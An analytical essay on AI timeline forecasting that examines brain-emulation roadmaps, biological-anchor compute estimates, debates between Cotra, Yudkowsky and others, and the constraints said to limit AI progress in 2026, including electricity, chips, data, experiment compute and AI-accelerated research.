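Henry Markram told a TED audience in Oxford in 2009 that building a human brain was possible within ten years. He was leading the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which simulated pieces of rat cortex in great detail, and the Human Brain Project adopted his goal in 2013. Europe promised it €1 billion, but it received €607 million over the decade.

Markram filled gaps in the data by inference. Blue Brain's software placed model neurons of known types at measured densities and connected them where their branches came close together. It then pruned the connections until the density of synapses matched experiments. Where rat data were missing, the team borrowed from mice, from animals of other ages or from neighbouring parts of the cortex. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was a statistically plausible brain, not a map of a real one. The models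 did reproduce several laboratory results, including how the cortex responds to the touch of a whisker, but many different sets of connections might also have reproduced them.

By 2024 the largest of these models had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

Money probably doesn't explain the gap. The project's 2010 proposal asked for supercomputers at least a thousand times as powerful as that year's best, and by 2024 the fastest, El Capitan, came close at 1.7 exaflops. Another €400 million would not have bought the missing measurements, because nobody could make them. The first synapse-resolution map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex appeared only in 2024, with 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells fully checked.

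The European Commission's favourable 2024 assessment judged the project by its later goal of shared infrastructure, which included the SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS neuromorphic machines. The original promise failed because, as critics said at the time, neuroscientists did not know enough to fill in the model.

### Which obstacles were real?

Computing was a poor choice of bottleneck for emulation. If computing power had been the main limit, someone would already have emulated a worm and a fly, and the field would be waiting for larger machines to run a mouse. For a human brain, memory and the links between chips could still be limiting, and the emulation may need detail at level 6 or below, which no existing machine could handle. But for now, faster computers wouldn't help researchers much.

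Sandberg and Bostrom did better on scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the main obstacles to a mouse connectome have been funding and the cost of correcting errors. Sandberg and Bostrom were also right that money helps less with gaps in understanding than with scanning or computing. They included that warning in a discussion of commercial funding but left it out of their conclusion, where it would have changed the forecast.

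These bottlenecks in brain emulation did not limit AI as a whole, because AI researchers never needed a scanned brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had said that AI might arrive before brain emulation. Brain mapping has come to depend on AI, which does most of the tracing in modern connectomes.

It is too early to judge the dates for a human emulation, but the earlier milestones are running late. The roadmap expected emulations of small mammals one to two decades before mid-century, yet invertebrate emulations are still unfinished 18 years after it appeared. Schons thinks the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could come within years and a human one within decades. In Sandberg's model, removing the hardware limit would bring the median date forward, because runs in which neuroscience was the last obstacle tended to finish earlier. The record with worms suggests a later date. AI that can design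 and interpret experiments may shorten the wait, but it would still need measurements from living brains.

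## Why a correct bottleneck can give a wrong forecast

Several of the roadmaps described real obstacles but were a poor guide to when capable AI would arrive, because an obstacle on one route to AI may not block the others.

Sandberg's rule for brain emulation, that success waits for whichever capability arrives last, holds for any single route. If the requirements of a route fall into place in years t₁, t₂ and so on, then

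T(route) = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

But people need only one route to succeed, so the goal arrives by the quickest:

T(goal) = min(T(A), T(B), T(C), …)

The table gives two routes to the same goal, with invented dates.

| Requirement | Route A: copy a brain | Route B: train a network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast enough computers | 2035 | 2024 |
| Data | 2045 (brain scans) | 2015 (text) |
| Know-how | 2060 (how neurons work) | 2026 (how to train) |
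| Route complete | 2060 | 2026 |

Someone who studied route A carefully would correctly conclude that neuroscience is its bottleneck. But a forecast of 2060 for the goal would be 34 years too late, because route B reaches it in 2026. If neuroscientists finished in 2030 instead, route A would be complete in 2045, when the scans are ready, but the goal would still arrive in 2026. A delay on route B would matter much more. If engineers learned how to train the network only in 2036, the goal would slip to 2036, and if they never learned, it would arrive in 2060 by route A.

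If a route works, the goal should arrive no later than that route's date. A bottleneck argument claims an earliest date, which holds only if the obstacle lies on every route. Both routes here need fast computers, but route B can manage with slower ones than the other route, so the computing requirement rules out only dates before 2024.

A forecast will be too early if it omits a requirement and too late if it omits a route to the goal. Suppose a forecaster gives one route a 40% chance of success by 2050 and hasn't thought of two others, each with a 20% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 62%. Real routes are seldom independent, because a chip shortage or a recession would slow all of them, so the right figure is probably between 40% and 62%.

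### The brain as evidence that AI is hard

The usual bottleneck argument, as the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described it in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), is that AI must be far off because the brain has some property that seems important, engineers can't reproduce it, and evolution took a very long time to produce it. Kokotajlo thought such arguments were worth almost nothing, because the brain would look the same even if AI were easy to build.

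Natural selection favoured intricate, efficient brains for reasons that don't apply to engineers. A brain ten times larger might do the same work with a simpler design, but it would use ten times the energy and make birth harder. A childhood ten times longer would give more experience, but more of the young would die before they could breed, so animals have instincts instead. Millions of individuals were also living and breeding over millions of generations anyway, so clever refinements required almost no extra resources.

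Some invented probabilities show how little the evidence should move anyone. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is easy at 25%. If it is easy, evolution would still have produced an intricate brain with a probability of 95%, and if it is hard, 99%. Learning that the brain is intricate then lowers the 25% to

(0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.99) = 24%

Kokotajlo has been right about most of the properties the roadmaps emphasized. Leading AI systems draw megawatts of power, keep memory separate from computation and do not use spiking neurons.

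Learning from little data is a harder case. For Kokotajlo, anyone arguing that it is a bottleneck has to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't work it out soon after they have large enough networks and enough training. He sketched such an argument, in which AI that transforms the world would have to run companies or design chips, where mistakes are expensive and experience comes slowly, and decades of work had not produced machines that learn from as few examples as people do. He thought this was a good argument but didn't accept it, partly because someone in 1895 could have said something just as plausible about the energy efficiency of birds.

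A person who read for eight hours a day for 50 years, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 3 billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 100 times as many, and Chinchilla on nearly 500 times. AI that needs this much data now writes software and proves theorems, so human-like data efficiency was not necessary for those tasks. It may still matter for work where examples are scarce, and a shortage of data from physical work does seem to be holding robots back.

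Kokotajlo's main comparison is with flight. A sceptic in the 1890s could have listed many things that birds did and machines couldn't, such as flapping or soaring for hours without effort, but aeroplanes turned out to need few of them. Kokotajlo's assistant collected data on engines and found that their power for a given weight matched bird muscle's at about the time the Wright brothers flew. Kokotajlo concluded that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, while insight and experiment determined who achieved it first.

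This is one case, and Kokotajlo called it weak evidence. He also chose power-to-weight ratio as the key variable after he knew the date of the first flight. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers studied birds extensively and built wind tunnels to test simple models of lift. The two accounts are compatible because the brothers could learn about wings from birds without copying feathers or flapping.

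### Forecasts that borrowed only the brain's computing power

Most of the roadmaps were plans to reproduce part of the brain's design. Other forecasters used only an estimate of how much computing a brain does and left the design to engineers. Their forecasts don't depend on a particular kind of machine, but they assume that AI will need about as much computing as a brain.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He scaled up from the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, to estimate that a whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, then extended the trend in computer speeds to predict when computers would reach that speed. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with past and present forecasters by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has Moravec predict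 human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky credits him with almost exactly the right date for the hardware, which arrived in 2008.

Readers who reread the book thought this was unfair. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted a passage predicting that $10 million supercomputers would reach the necessary speed before 2010, but $1,000 personal computers only by 2030. Another reader cited a passage predicting human equivalence in 40 years, which would mean 2028. On that reading, Moravec's forecast still looks respectable in late 2026.

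In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. A $1,000 graphics card in 2026 performs about 50 trillion 32-bit operations a second, roughly 1/400 of his estimate for the brain. AI became capable anyway because companies spent billions of dollars on computers, while Kurzweil's forecast was for a $1,000 home machine.

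Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is the most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. It gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, but does not forecast when AI will match the brain. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, summarises the reasoning behind the middle of the range: a brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one spike a second, and each spike counts as about one operation. One H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so Carlsmith's range is equivalent to between a hundredth of a chip and a hundred chips.

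Moravec and Kurzweil counted only the computing needed to run a mind, while Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated what it would take to train one. Her 2020 report forecast transformative AI. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years rather than every 25.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that the trained model would need 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, ten times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, and would have about 10¹⁵ parameters. She then used scaling laws to make three estimates of the training computation, each assuming a different length of task that the model must finish before it learns whether it did well. She added three estimates from biology and gave each of the six a weight.

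| Basis of the estimate | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a brain does in a human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks lasting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Everything that animal brains have computed since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

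The weights leave 10% unassigned. The last row multiplies 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals alive at any moment and 10⁵ operations a second for each, assuming every animal is a nematode worm. Cotra then projected when someone could afford each total as computing got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

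Cotra's median forecast now looks late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s and traces the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had relied on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to between two and three years because she expected slower progress on a broader task, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her estimate implies that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 30% a year, while the actual improvement for leading models has been about 200% a year.

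Growth in computation and gains from better algorithms multiply, so errors in estimating them compound. Cotra's inputs imply that the effective computation behind the best models would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Getting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations to 10³³ takes about 17 years at the slower rate, which would be 2037, and about nine at the faster one. Cotra's date was later than 2037 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, it gave 2030.

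Cotra had shortened her own timelines. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman 2022) reported her new median of 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already seemed much too conservative.

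Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the childhood estimate. Economic growth has not sped up tenfold, so that estimate was too low. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, an eighth of the smallest estimate for a brain-sized network. By this rough conversion, current models are near the lower end of Cotra's main range.

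### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks AI forecasts should not start from numbers about the brain, even accurate ones. If comparing computation were a valid way to date AI, comparing power should be too. A brain runs on 20 watts, but AI did not arrive when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons clearly use energy very differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems reasonable only because people know less about how they use it.

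In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes given that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the available computing, so he had nothing to say about the other two. The argument fits the formula for a single route, since Moravec dated one requirement and treated it as the last to be met.

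Yudkowsky also expected somebody to find a better method of building AI than the one Cotra's estimate assumed. He wrote that if human-level AI came in 2040, it would come by "some route that you don't know how to take". Researchers look for more efficient ways to reach a goal, so a forecast based on today's method should tend to be too late.

Cotra had allowed for this. As Alexander explains, she saw her calculation partly as an upper limit on the date, since someone might find a cheaper route before anyone could afford her expensive one. She also saw reasons why it might be too early, so she treated it as a central estimate. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended using the calculation to set bounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that computing was probably not the only obstacle and that nobody would build AI in quite the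 way the model assumed. He still thought transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, because computing would be so plentiful by then and people would have had so long to solve the other problems.

Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the expensive route works, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Nobody has published a run that large, so no one has tested the guess exactly, but much smaller models trained with added reinforcement learning have already far surpassed GPT-3. Alexander points out that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning, but that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI before 2050. Yudkowsky had expected that either deep learning would succeed quickly or something else would come along first, and deep learning did succeed quickly.

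The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Yudkowsky that forecasts should focus most on computing because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy objected that no amount of computing would let a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computing helps, and that new methods mostly matter because they extend that range.

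Christiano described a test that compares hardware and software progress in chess. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, and modern hardware would have made that much computing over 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore seems to matter more for reaching the 1995 standard, but software seems to matter more for reaching the 2015 standard, because nobody can scale the old programs up that far. Forecasters can treat better algorithms as a multiplier on computing while one method keeps improving, but not when the method changes.

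Yudkowsky seems right that a number from the brain can't give a date by itself. But the faster effective computation grows, the less the exact number matters. Cotra's six estimates span 17 orders of magnitude. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, models starting from GPT-3 would cross the whole span by about 2051. At 10.7-fold a year, they would cross it by about 2037. No company could keep up the faster rate for that long, but even a few years of it would make the growth rate matter much more than the choice between two of the estimates.

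Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a joke that strong AI is always 30 years away. Cotra's median forecast was 32 years out in 2020 but 18 years out by 2022, which does not fit that pattern.

### How far the lesson goes

These six roadmaps can't show that bottleneck arguments are usually wrong. They came from a small group of people in the same few years, Sandberg worked on two of them, and all six looked to the brain. Forecasters of human-level AI also have no resolved forecasts to learn from. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this among the field's main weaknesses and want outsiders to attack the assumptions of influential computing-based models, as reviewers do with climate models.

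Large trained networks also look like a more obvious route in hindsight than they did at the time. Yudkowsky recalls that in 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged 107 separate models because nobody had a standard way to improve a single model by giving it more computing power. Roadmap writers in 2008 were not alone in leaving out large trained networks, but the omission was harder to excuse by 2013.

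Some people who wrote the roadmaps were also seeking funding. Anyone who wants to build a brain-like chip has a reason to say that the lack of one is holding AI back, so some of the errors may come from salesmanship rather than from the form of the argument. Funders' forecasts raise a similar suspicion. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy's poorly founded timelines had controlled where its money went. According to a reply to the post, Cotra's was the only Open Philanthropy report with a median of about 30 years, and beliefs about timelines made little difference to the organization's grants for technical research.

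Some bottlenecks are real. Nobody flew a powered airplane until engines were light enough. The difficulty of moving data has shaped the design of every large AI chip, and brain emulation researchers still lack the measurements they need. Computing power was a real bottleneck too, since nobody could build anything like today's AI on the computers of 1988. Anyone who dismissed every bottleneck because brain-like chips proved unnecessary would have made worse forecasts than the roadmaps did.

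### Questions to put to a bottleneck argument

An obstacle blocks a goal only if it lies on every route there. The quickest check is to try to describe a route that avoids it. For AI, there are routes that avoid spiking neurons. The answer also depends on how the forecaster defines the goal. There are few ways to copy a particular person's brain without scanning it, so a shortage of scans is a much stronger bottleneck for emulation than for machine intelligence.

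A forecast based on a real bottleneck can still be wrong if money or a substitute can remove the bottleneck. Companies got around the power wall by using numbers with fewer bits and buying more electricity, but money could not have bought the Human Brain Project the measurements it lacked. A bottleneck that spending can remove matters to a forecast only if removing it costs more than anyone will pay.

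Hasler and Marr expressed the power wall in watts per tera-MAC, so anyone can check how far chips have moved past it, whereas Werbos's universal learner had no comparable measure. But measuring one obstacle well can draw attention away from the others, as it did for Moravec. Cotra's largest error was in the input she had studied least. Forecasters have since begun to measure AI directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a model that estimates the computing needed for an automated programmer from the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish.

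How long a bottleneck lasts depends partly on who is working to remove it. Karnofsky expected that if something other than computing became the main obstacle, there would be powerful incentives to deal with it. This is a good reason to doubt that an obstacle facing the large AI companies will last, since they can assign thousands of engineers to it and spend billions of dollars on it. Few people work on brain emulation, so its obstacles could last for decades even if none of them is especially hard.

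## The bottlenecks now said to limit AI

People who make bottleneck arguments about AI in 2026 seldom mention spikes or dendrites. Most are responding to short timelines, forecasts that AI will match leading human experts within a few years. They doubt that the world can supply enough electricity, chips or training data, or that AI will have enough computing power to test its own research ideas. They also point to the slow pace of laboratories and hospitals, and to the mistakes AI makes on long tasks.

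### Forecasts made in 2026

Published forecasts still differ by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s.

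The AI Futures Project has changed its view the most. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they expected training computation and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated programmer forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

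In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define a superhuman AI researcher as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

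Their simpler methods mostly extend recent trends. Extending the recent pace of progress gives mid to late 2027, and extending the gains reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. None of these trends would show a bottleneck that starts to limit progress next year. Their model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now think has happened, and they have no firm explanation for the error.

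### Electricity, chips and money

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade. Its central estimates were 2 × 10²⁹ operations for electricity (the tightest constraint), 9 × 10²⁹ for chip production, 2 × 10³⁰ for data, and 3 × 10³¹ for the delay in sending signals across a very large cluster. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the electricity limit in early 2029.

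Trends in the largest data centres point to a similar date. If the power capacity of the largest site keeps growing 2.3-fold a year from 1.1 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it will reach about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2029, as much as all AI data centres had at the end of 2025. At current trends in capacity and chip prices, that site would cost around $800 billion. Companies can spread a training run over several sites and build their own gas turbines, but the growth of the past few years can't last much beyond 2029.

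That would slow AI without stopping it, and would do little to delay anything expected in 2027. Limited electricity is therefore a better argument against forecasts for the 2030s than against the shortest timelines.

Spending relieves a shortage of chips more slowly than a shortage of electricity. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most advanced AI chips, three companies make nearly all the stacked memory beside them, and a new factory takes years to build. Investors may also lose patience. According to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said that AI revenue doesn't sustain the industry's capital spending and called self-improving AI a key part of the case for investing. If so, the supply of chips depends partly on whether investors keep believing the short timelines.

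### Training data

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end because "we have but one internet". That year Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough check. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens would train a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, about 54 times as many as Grok 4 took. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that scale around the start of 2028.

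Reinforcement learning already offers a way round this by letting a model produce its own practice material. Ivanov found that open models kept improving about half as fast even at a fixed pretraining loss. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply to legal advice or long-term planning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats data as a separate input, because a shortage could hold back what models can do even while research on algorithms moves quickly.

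### Would automated researchers run out of computing power?

The most technical dispute is over whether computing power would limit progress once AI does AI research. Better algorithms would let a company run more and better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would find better algorithms. Some forecasters expect this loop to produce an intelligence explosion from software alone. Others object that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so adding researchers without adding chips would leave many of them waiting to run experiments.

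Economists describe the trade-off with a production function that has constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research output F as

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power used for research, L is human or AI research labour, and γ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If salaries rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing per researcher. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

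Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, so that output is also 1. Labour then rises to 100 while computing stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

F = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1.98

Even unlimited labour would remove only the small second fraction, so output could not rise above 2. If σ is 1, output is √100, or 10, and has no upper limit as labour grows.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
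|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 imposes a ceiling, but the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. At 0.9 it is 512, which would hardly count as a bottleneck. Showing that computing and labour are complements is therefore not enough to establish a bottleneck.

A one-off jump in output is also not an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent φ captures whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Better algorithms also raise L, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. An explosion then requires

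- φ > 1 if σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1
- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1

With invented values of φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the sum is 0.9 when σ is 1, so progress speeds up and then fades. When σ is above 1, the sum is 1.3 and progress keeps accelerating. Whitfill and Wu think φ > 1 is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources from 2014 to 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But the best models also grew, so a full-scale experiment needed far more computing. When the researchers measured computing by the number of near-full-scale experiments it could pay for, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable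 from zero. The same data therefore support either an easy explosion or none at all, depending on how computing is measured.

The data are also weak. According to a press report, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-scale experiments is constant, so they warn that the near-zero estimate could be badly wrong.

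Much depends on whether researchers need full-scale experiments. If a test a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind changes nothing in the long run. For a lasting effect, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

Other industries offer some guidance. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that most of the economy shows some dependence between inputs, with a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval as an example. The study estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7, which corresponds to a ceiling of five in the table. Critics reply that such estimates should not be applied to a hundredfold change. For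 example, an economist who studied an AI company that used an abacus, and found equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5, would have concluded that a warehouse of modern chips could at most double the company's output.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

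*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too, so outsiders can't check the finding.

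If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Assuming equal shares and an elasticity of 1, research labour must have risen by the square of that. Given the uncertainty, Cotra estimates a rise of four to nine times, and closer to ten by now because the easy ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff report a rise of about twelve times.

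The match is suggestive, but it doesn't establish the elasticity, σ. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise about 6-fold if σ is 1 and about 11.5-fold if it is 0.7. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough without extra computing. The staff's figure fits an elasticity of 0.7 as well as it fits Cotra's account of ideas getting harder to find.

Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with faster researchers would also give them more computing for experiments. If so, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, and nobody has yet observed the case in the table, where labour multiplies while computing stays fixed.

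Lines of code give a separate estimate. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, supposes that coding used to take half a researcher's time. If coding and other work had to be done in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because researchers would have no use for more. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, and Kwa puts the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work at 0.5 or more.

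This is a different elasticity from the one between labour and computing. Kwa estimates that each researcher gets about 2.8 times as much done, or about twice as much if AI writes wordier code. Under a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research only 1.77 times as fast.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company said its capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing and organisational investment. In a late November interview, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI-assisted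 improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. The October report deserves more weight because it was supported by figures, while the interview came amid a run of product launches.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell by how much. The next year should show more about how large the speed-up can get. If research labour keeps multiplying and the speed-up stalls near twofold, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is probably low. If the speed-up passes four or fivefold without a matching increase in computing, the bottleneck is too far off to matter for current forecasts.

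### Experiments that run at the speed of the world

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that physical experiments limit how much AI can speed up research, because cells, animals and chemical reactions take time and many experiments have to be done in sequence. He still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, because better ideas and tools would let researchers learn more from each experiment.

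The first Covid vaccines are an example of this delay. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so a perfect AI designer would have saved only those two days. Trials, manufacturing and review took another eleven months, even though governments paid for companies to overlap steps that normally come one after another.

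Money and urgency shortened a process that usually takes years, so the obstacle can shrink. But some of it will remain for every new medicine, because people won't take an untested drug. How much it matters to AI forecasts depends on the goal. Research on algorithms needs chips and almost no laboratories, and mathematics needs neither. Work on robots, medicines and brain emulation needs new measurements.

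### Reliability on long tasks

Long jobs depend heavily on whether AI can judge its own work, because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it will finish with no errors left 90% of the time.

Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a serious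 weakness in a system that has to catch its own errors.

Human review becomes a bottleneck when AI can't check its own work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes an October study, reported by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. If the human share is half and the tasks go in fixed proportions, perfect automation of the rest only doubles output. If the share falls to a tenth, output can rise tenfold. Progress could therefore look slow until late in the automation process and then become very fast.

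The length of task that AI can finish would be a natural measure of this obstacle, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says nobody knows how long the tasks would have to be for an AI to count as an automated programmer. The forecasters now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers.

### Old arguments and new ones

The table puts the four questions from the previous section to each obstacle.

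| Obstacle | Is there a route around it? | Can money or a substitute remove it? | Can outsiders measure it? | Who is working on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No | Yes, until about 2029 | Yes, in gigawatts | AI companies and utilities |
| Chips and memory | No | Yes, but factories take years | Yes | A few manufacturers with full order books |
| Training text | Yes, practice on tasks that software can check | Largely | Roughly | AI companies |
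| Computing for experiments | Perhaps, through small tests | Yes, while companies can buy more chips | Poorly, with estimates from 0 to 2.58 | AI companies |
| Physical experiments | Yes for software, no for medicine | Only in part | Yes, in months or years | Laboratories and regulators |
| Reliability | No, if AI must work alone | Human review, at a cost | In part | AI companies |

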